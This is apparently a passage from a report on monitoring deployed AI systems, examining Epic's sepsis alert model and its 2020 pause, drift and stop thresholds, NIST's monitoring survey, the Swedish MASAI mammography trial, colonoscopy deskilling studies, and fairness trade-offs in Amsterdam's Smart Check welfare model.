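A nurse who examined every patient at the first alert would see about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and for each one found, two others would develop sepsis without any alert. A correct alert also helps little if staff are already treating the patient. Only about 5 of the 22 patients with correct alerts had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 could have made a difference.

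Epic disputed the findings. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson said the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also considered the threshold low, and better suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients than to ward doctors and nurses. The company rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers can see the full formula.

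The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have cut the 159 false alerts but added to the 44 missed cases, and Michigan's choice was within Epic's suggested range. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a different setting could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

A more basic disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but an alert would help most in the cases they overlook.

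### Later tests of the original model

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already noticed. They scored the model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later predictions. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

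| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model had apparently been relying on doctors' orders that reflected their existing suspicions, a problem known as label leakage. Part of the fall occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51.

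Results at other hospitals were mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, and that 7.6% of its alerts were correct. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The alerts therefore tend to be less accurate in hospitals with many very sick patients, where they would be most useful.

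The best evidence in the model's favour is a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, reports the results. With a sepsis flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, identifies the warning system as Epic's.

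Unlike the accuracy studies, the trial measured what happened to patients. But it tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so much of the gain may have come from the pharmacist getting the drug to the bedside quickly. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the model at another institution that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90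 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The results support Epic's earlier point about tuning, although the company had also redesigned the model.

The number of alerts is still a problem. Based on the published rates, if Michigan set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, it would get about 188 alerts per 1,000 visits, almost the same as the old model's 181 per 1,000 admissions. About 25 of those alerts would be correct, and 16 cases would go without an alert, compared with 44 under the old model. Some of that improvement comes from differences between the studies. The 2026 study used a different definition of sepsis, included emergency visits, and left out patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

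No single alert threshold suits every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without testing it could miss many more cases than it expected.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, was more cautious and ran a silent trial before considering the new version for clinical use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they applied. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

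*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results that depend even more on what is counted. The researchers ran the new version silently at three hospitals in and around Boston, without training it on local patients. When they used only the peak score from each stay, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how staff encounter alerts, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

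Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Muting might lower the AUC of a locally trained model less, but a hospital that plans to mute alerts should still test the model with muting on.

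Adoption has not closely followed the evidence. Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still using the original.

### The pause in April 2020

According to Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI, nurses were the first to report that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable in the first weeks of the pandemic. The committee decided to stop the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

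Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, including Singh, give the reason in a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had once been evidence of bacterial infection, but now it often came from a virus.

The letter describes the model as deactivated, but Kamran and colleagues had scores for Michigan patients up to December 2020, so the software apparently kept running. In MANAGE 2.4's terms, the hospital disengaged the model rather than deactivating it.

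Neither the letter nor the later study of alert numbers names a replacement. Doctors and nurses presumably relied on their own judgement, as they had also done while the alert was running. In 85% of cases in Kamran and colleagues' data, clinicians had ordered some treatment or test for sepsis before the patient met the definition. Michigan could therefore switch off the alert at short notice.

Alerts also rose outside Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems before and after their first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in three weeks. Some of this increase was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the daily number of alerts also rose by 43%, from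 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

It is less clear that the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19. If the pandemic raised nearly everyone's score, far more patients would cross a fixed threshold of 6 even though the ranking stayed much the same. Stopping the alerts was defensible either way, because nurses in an overfull hospital could not respond to all of them.

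The pause also had little to do with the model's more serious fault. The AUC of 0.63 came from records that ended six months before the pause, so the model had performed poorly in normal times too. The committee acted because of a sudden change that nurses could feel. Missed cases are much harder to notice on a ward because no alert appears on the screen.

Michigan later resumed the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that all four of their sites, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new version, which Michigan did in November 2024. They do not say when the alerts resumed or what test the model had to pass first. They wanted to run both versions silently, but judged this infeasible because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care.

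### Kinds of drift

Finlayson and colleagues use the term dataset shift for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use. The mismatch may exist from the start or arise later through drift. They group the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

A routine update to the record software may redefine a variable without anyone telling the people responsible for the model. A city hospital that takes over rural practices gets a different mix of patients. After insurers began to reimburse sepsis differently from other causes of death, hospitals documented more of it, whether or not more patients had it. The alert itself may also prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. More patients will then meet a definition of sepsis based on those orders, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

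How easily a hospital can detect drift depends mainly on what has changed in the data. It can see within days that more patients have a fever or that a laboratory result has stopped arriving. A change in how fever relates to sepsis is harder to detect because the inputs may look normal. To find it, the hospital has to compare predictions with diagnoses, which become reliable only later. Hospitals faced both kinds of change at once during the COVID-19 pandemic.

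Some changes in the data are harmless. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system that compared hospital data over rolling 14-day windows. It detected shifts during COVID-19 and when two hospital blood tests became less common. A more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, produced no detectable shift at two hospitals, although Finlayson and colleagues give it as an example of a risky change.

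Slow drift is easier to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* covers a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would have missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than among the earlier patients. False alarms therefore rose by an average of less than one per 100 patients each year over nearly a decade. Dutta and colleagues checked the accuracy of Epic's new version every week and found no drift, but their trial lasted less than six months.

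Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of detecting drift between two groups. A committee monitors the statistics and learns of planned changes, such as a new laboratory test, while clinicians report predictions that don't fit their own judgement. Staff need an easy way to report a concern and need to hear what came of it. Otherwise they may stop reading the alerts, and the committee would lose its best source of information.

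### Setting a stop threshold

A committee can also decide in advance how many alerts are too many. In a hypothetical hospital with 500 admissions a week, where 18% of patients normally trigger an alert, an average week has 90 such patients, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation of the weekly share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the normal share and n is the number of admissions. Here it is the square root of 0.18 × 0.82 / 500, or about 1.7 percentage points. A limit three standard deviations above normal is therefore about 23%, or 116 patients in a week.

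Chance alone would push the hospital over this limit about once in ten years. If the true rate jumped to 30%, the first week would almost certainly exceed the limit. If it rose only to 21%, each week would have about a one in eight chance of exceeding it, and the committee might wait two months for a signal. The formula also assumes that admissions are independent, but infections come in clusters. A real hospital should therefore check how much its rate varied in past years, and would probably need a somewhat higher limit.

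Figures from the 24-hospital study provide a rough test of the rule. Before the pandemic, the average hospital in that study had about 420 patients on a given day, and 9% of them triggered an alert. The same calculation gives a limit of about 13%. The average share was 11% in the second week after the first COVID-19 case and 15% in the third, so a weekly check would have flagged the increase at the end of the third week. Michigan stopped its alerts within the following week, so relying on its nurses was nearly as fast as using the formula would have been.

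An upper limit on the alert rate catches sudden surges, whether they come from a new disease or a faulty data feed. A lower limit, about 13% in the invented hospital, is also necessary because an update that disconnects a laboratory result may make the model send too few alerts. Neither limit would catch a model that has been poor from the start, because both are set around its usual alert rate. They would also miss a change that makes the model flag the wrong patients if the number flagged stays the same.

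To catch that, the hospital has to check how many alerts were correct. Suppose 12% normally are, or about 11 of the 90 alerts in a week. A limit three standard deviations below normal would then be fewer than two correct alerts a week, and even a model that had become half as accurate would rarely produce so few. Over four weeks, the limit would be about 25 correct alerts out of 360, against the usual 43. The hospital would then probably detect that accuracy had halved, but only after a month. The committee would also need to review a sample of patients without alerts, because the missed cases are among them.

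The alert rate may also rise because more patients have sepsis, and an automatic shutdown would then remove the warning when the hospital needs it most. The limit could instead trigger a same-day review by someone with the authority to stop the alerts. If nobody can do the review in time, pausing the alerts by default is relatively safe where staff still look for sepsis themselves, but much riskier where they have come to rely on the alerts.

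### NIST's report on monitoring

The lack of agreed methods for this kind of work extends well beyond hospitals. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). They started with 23 papers and expanded to 87 by following citations and suggestions. NIST also held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

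The result is six categories of monitoring, which a hospital could apply to a sepsis alert:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended, for example whether its alerts are still correct as often as before.
- Operational: whether the service runs reliably, including whether a new score arrives every 15 minutes.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, such as whether nurses still read the alerts.
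- Security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance: whether it meets the relevant laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The Epic studies fit that pattern, since most measure how well the model ranks patients and few measure what nurses and doctors do after an alert.

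Across all six categories, the most basic problem is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants often did not know what to measure, and the right measures vary by use. Organisations that use a system may also be unable to see how it works or what data it was trained on, and they have no well-developed way to share information about failures. Michigan, for example, stopped its alerts in April 2020, but the letter describing the decision did not appear until July 2021. Other obstacles include the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff, privacy, and competitive pressure to release systems quickly.

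Rao and colleagues concentrate on generative AI and collect problems rather than test solutions, so their report does not recommend an alert limit for hospitals. Some workshop participants were unsure what an organisation should do once its monitoring detects an anomaly. When the nurses complained, Michigan at least had a committee with the authority to stop the alerts without waiting for proof that the model was at fault.

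## AI in cancer screening: trials against ordinary practice

Most studies of the Epic alert measured how well its model ranked patients, and only the small trial in Cleveland compared patients treated with and without it. Swedish researchers made that kind of comparison in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women in a national breast screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022. The final results appeared in January 2026.

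Screening programmes had reason to be careful. An older generation of detection software had increased false alarms and costs so much that its use in screening could not be justified, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report.

### Who reads each scan

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). They can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 second readings. These second readings add a lot of work, and many countries are short of radiologists.

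In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists displayed only after looking at the scan without them. The system also flagged about 1% of scans as very high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall women whose scans had this flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

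The AI score determined how many radiologists read a scan, but at least one read every scan, and only radiologists could decide on a recall. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest flag.

This suggests that radiologists did not simply accept the system's warnings. It is harder to tell whether a low score made them less careful. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, ideally so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Any tumours they missed because of a low score would appear only later.

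The clinic's image archive assigned each examination to a group at random after the radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The trial had no exclusion criteria, and only 172 of 106,106 women opted out, so its participants were almost exactly the people the programme normally serves. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

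### A safety limit set in advance

The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. The programme normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women screened, and they could halt the trial if the rate in the AI group was three or lower. At the check, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.1 without it, so the trial continued.

This stop threshold had a number and a date, but it was lenient. A detection rate of 3.1 per 1,000 women would have passed, even though it would have meant about 76 fewer cancers found than usual among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The check also came late, with the first figures ready on 20 September 2022, less than three months before the last woman enrolled. Lång and colleagues had calculated that a reliable comparison needed 80,000 women. For an earlier warning, they monitored the overall recall rate throughout the trial,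 because a fall below the clinic's usual 2.1% could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

### Cancers found at screening and afterwards

Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results for the whole trial in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the cancers diagnosed after a normal result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). The counts of these cancers are in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

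| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a normal result | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers, raised almost the same number of false alarms and did 44% fewer readings. Nobody measured the time saved, but at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, it would be about 970 hours of a radiologist's work. The clinic would have to weigh the price of the software against that saving, and the researchers had not yet finished their cost analysis.

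Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and treating it exposes her to surgery or drugs she did not need. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main in situ type, which is reassuring. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were low-grade, and some of those may also have been harmless.

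The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and in 20% to 30% of cases the earlier mammogram looks highly suspicious in retrospect. If replacing the second radiologist had caused screening to miss dangerous tumours, many of them would have appeared as interval cancers.

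Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI-supported reading was "non-inferior" on this measure, meaning they could be reasonably confident that it was not worse than the old method by more than a margin set in advance, here 20%. In effect, the researchers had openly accepted that up to 20% more interval cancers, or about 19 extra in a group of this size, would be tolerable given the work saved.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result narrowly met the margin of 1.20. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper end of the interval would have been 1.21, according to a standard formula that reproduces the published interval, and the result would have missed the margin.

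The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference was 11 cases, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. Nevertheless, ecancer reports that AI-supported mammography "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues present this as a description, not a tested result.

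Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the other 65 were probably either tumours that ordinary reading would have found at a later screening or cases of overdiagnosis. Earlier detection would be a benefit and should lead to fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round. Until researchers have followed the women through that round, they can't tell how much of the gain is useful.

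The same problem affects sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening. It was 81% with AI and 74% without, but finding harmless tumours also raises it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that none of the trial's reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Other clinics and later versions

Radiologists read all the scans at one centre in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. A clinic with newer staff might lose more by giving up the second reader. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the system worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

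In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. A radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) therefore questioned how far the results apply there. AI-STREAM, a non-randomised study in South Korea's national programme, provides some evidence on single reading. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The review also covers ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and cancer detection was non-inferior.

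The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of the AI system Transpara. Using one version made the comparison clear, but the final results appeared nearly five years after the first woman enrolled. An updated version might score the same scans differently and so change which ones get a second reader. Even without an update, only 7% of scans in the trial received a score of 10, although the developer had calibrated the system to give that score to about 10%.

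Repeating a trial of this size for every update would be impractical. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run new versions of the system on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. Like any test on stored cases, this would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores and marks. Lång and colleagues consider it more important for clinics to monitor the system's performance in use.

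Lång says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported reading, and that in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems.

### Doctors working without the AI

MASAI's radiologists kept reading scans without AI because they rolled a die before every session. Once a clinic uses AI for every scan, its radiologists no longer get that practice. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability deskilling, and the most discussed evidence for it comes from colonoscopy.

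In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Across 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by an average of about eight percentage points.

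*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system's introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

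| Period | AI used | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2025), Romańczyk calls the result a surprise and suggests that over-reliance on AI partly explains it. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the system was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

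If they are right, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. In the three months after AI was introduced, doctors did better with it (25.3%) than without it (22.4%). But they had done better still before it was introduced, although the difference between that earlier rate and the rate with AI could be due to chance. A trial in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI might therefore compare AI with a weakened version of ordinary practice.

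The same could have happened in MASAI, since its radiologists alternated too. But without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the programme's usual rate, which is some evidence that the 29% gain did not come from worse reading in the comparison group.

The Polish result has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take patients from waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 afterwards. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain why the detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it. Busier doctors may also have examined each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took.

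Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high for a few months. Five of the 19 doctors accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear how much cancer the missed growths would have caused.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but one of their defences is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They argue that a general change over time is unlikely because such experienced doctors would not gain or lose much skill in a few months. By the same reasoning, a few months with AI should not have eroded their skill either. A lapse in attention on days without AI is a more plausible explanation.

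### A later trial and its different question

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

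Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

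The two studies address different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. Mori worked on both the Polish study, which is the main evidence for deskilling, and the Norwegian study, which is the best evidence against a lasting effect.

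Other results are also more encouraging than the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own. Overall, the evidence makes a lasting loss of skill look unlikely over the periods studied, but a temporary one remains plausible.

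### Why the fallback may be weaker than before

Even a temporary loss of skill matters when a hospital has to switch a system off at short notice. The right comparison for a decision to stop is with what the staff can do without AI now, rather than what they could do before it was introduced. Taking the Polish figures at face value, a centre's detection rate would be 28.4% before AI and 25.3% with it, which might suggest that the system was doing harm. If the centre switched it off, however, its doctors would start at about 22.4%, and the patients examined in the first weeks would be worse off than with the faulty system.

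The fallback can also weaken if there are too few radiologists. In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 scans, and radiologists read them in the ordinary way. This was easy because they were still double-reading half of all scans. If a clinic used AI for everyone and then had to switch it off, the number of readings per woman would rise by about 80%. A clinic that had cut staff to match the lower workload would have to delay results or have only one radiologist read each scan, without the AI support that had made single reading acceptable.

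A hospital can measure how well its staff would manage with the AI switched off by keeping some days free of AI and recording their performance. For comparison, it also needs many results from before the AI was introduced. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a colonoscopy centre would need just over 800 examinations without AI both before and after the introduction. That is slightly more than the four Polish centres together did in three months, so a single centre might need a year, and an individual doctor much longer.

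If the system works, doctors will detect less on days without AI. In MASAI, radiologists reading without AI found about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. A mammography clinic can avoid some of this loss by having radiologists practise on stored scans whose outcomes it already knows. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way because a recording can test whether a doctor notices a growth, but not whether the doctor would have pointed the camera at it.

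## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a pilot that led to withdrawal

The cancer screening trials could compare AI with doctors' existing results because hospitals had recorded those results for years. Government offices often have no such baseline. NL Times (2024) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit looked at 120 government AI systems in 2024, and that for 42 of them it was unclear whether they met expectations.

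The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and also checked how its own caseworkers made that choice. It withdrew the model in November 2023, after a pilot on live applications. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

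### How caseworkers chose whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, but according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

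Overlooking an error can also hurt applicants, since they have to repay any excess they receive. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, more than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

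Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city had also once used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### The model and the choice of a fairness measure

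For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each item of data, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The final version used 15 items, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

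The model only picked applications for investigation. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after that. One investigator checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department decided on the benefit. Staff also received training and work instructions against automation bias. These steps could prevent an unjust refusal, but they offered less protection against a needless investigation, which is itself a harm.

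The city wanted that harm to fall evenly on different groups, and there are several ways to measure whether it does. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
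| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

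The second row is the product of the first and the third (for Dutch applicants, 0.346 × 0.396 = 0.137). If the city equalised the second row between the two groups while the model still flagged one group more often, the third row would have to differ. In these data, investigators judged that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. With a gap like that, no realistic model can treat the two groups equally on every row. The gap might reflect bias among the investigators, whose judgements were the only standard available.

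### The objections of the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The city first presented the plan in late 2021 to the council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, lists three concerns. Members considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. They objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

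The developers acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables. But they could not resolve the objection about proportionality by changing the model, because it would have applied even to a perfectly accurate one. The council stopped taking part after six months, and the city went ahead without its approval. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

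### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

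The analysts then did the same calculation for the caseworkers and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers more often made mistakes about women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations test their staff this way before introducing a model. Without the test, the city would have known that the model was biased but not whether it was worse than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse, the model was worse for vulnerable groups.

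To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among people who had not needed it, it did the reverse. The model therefore learned a weaker connection between risk and the features non-Western applicants tended to share.

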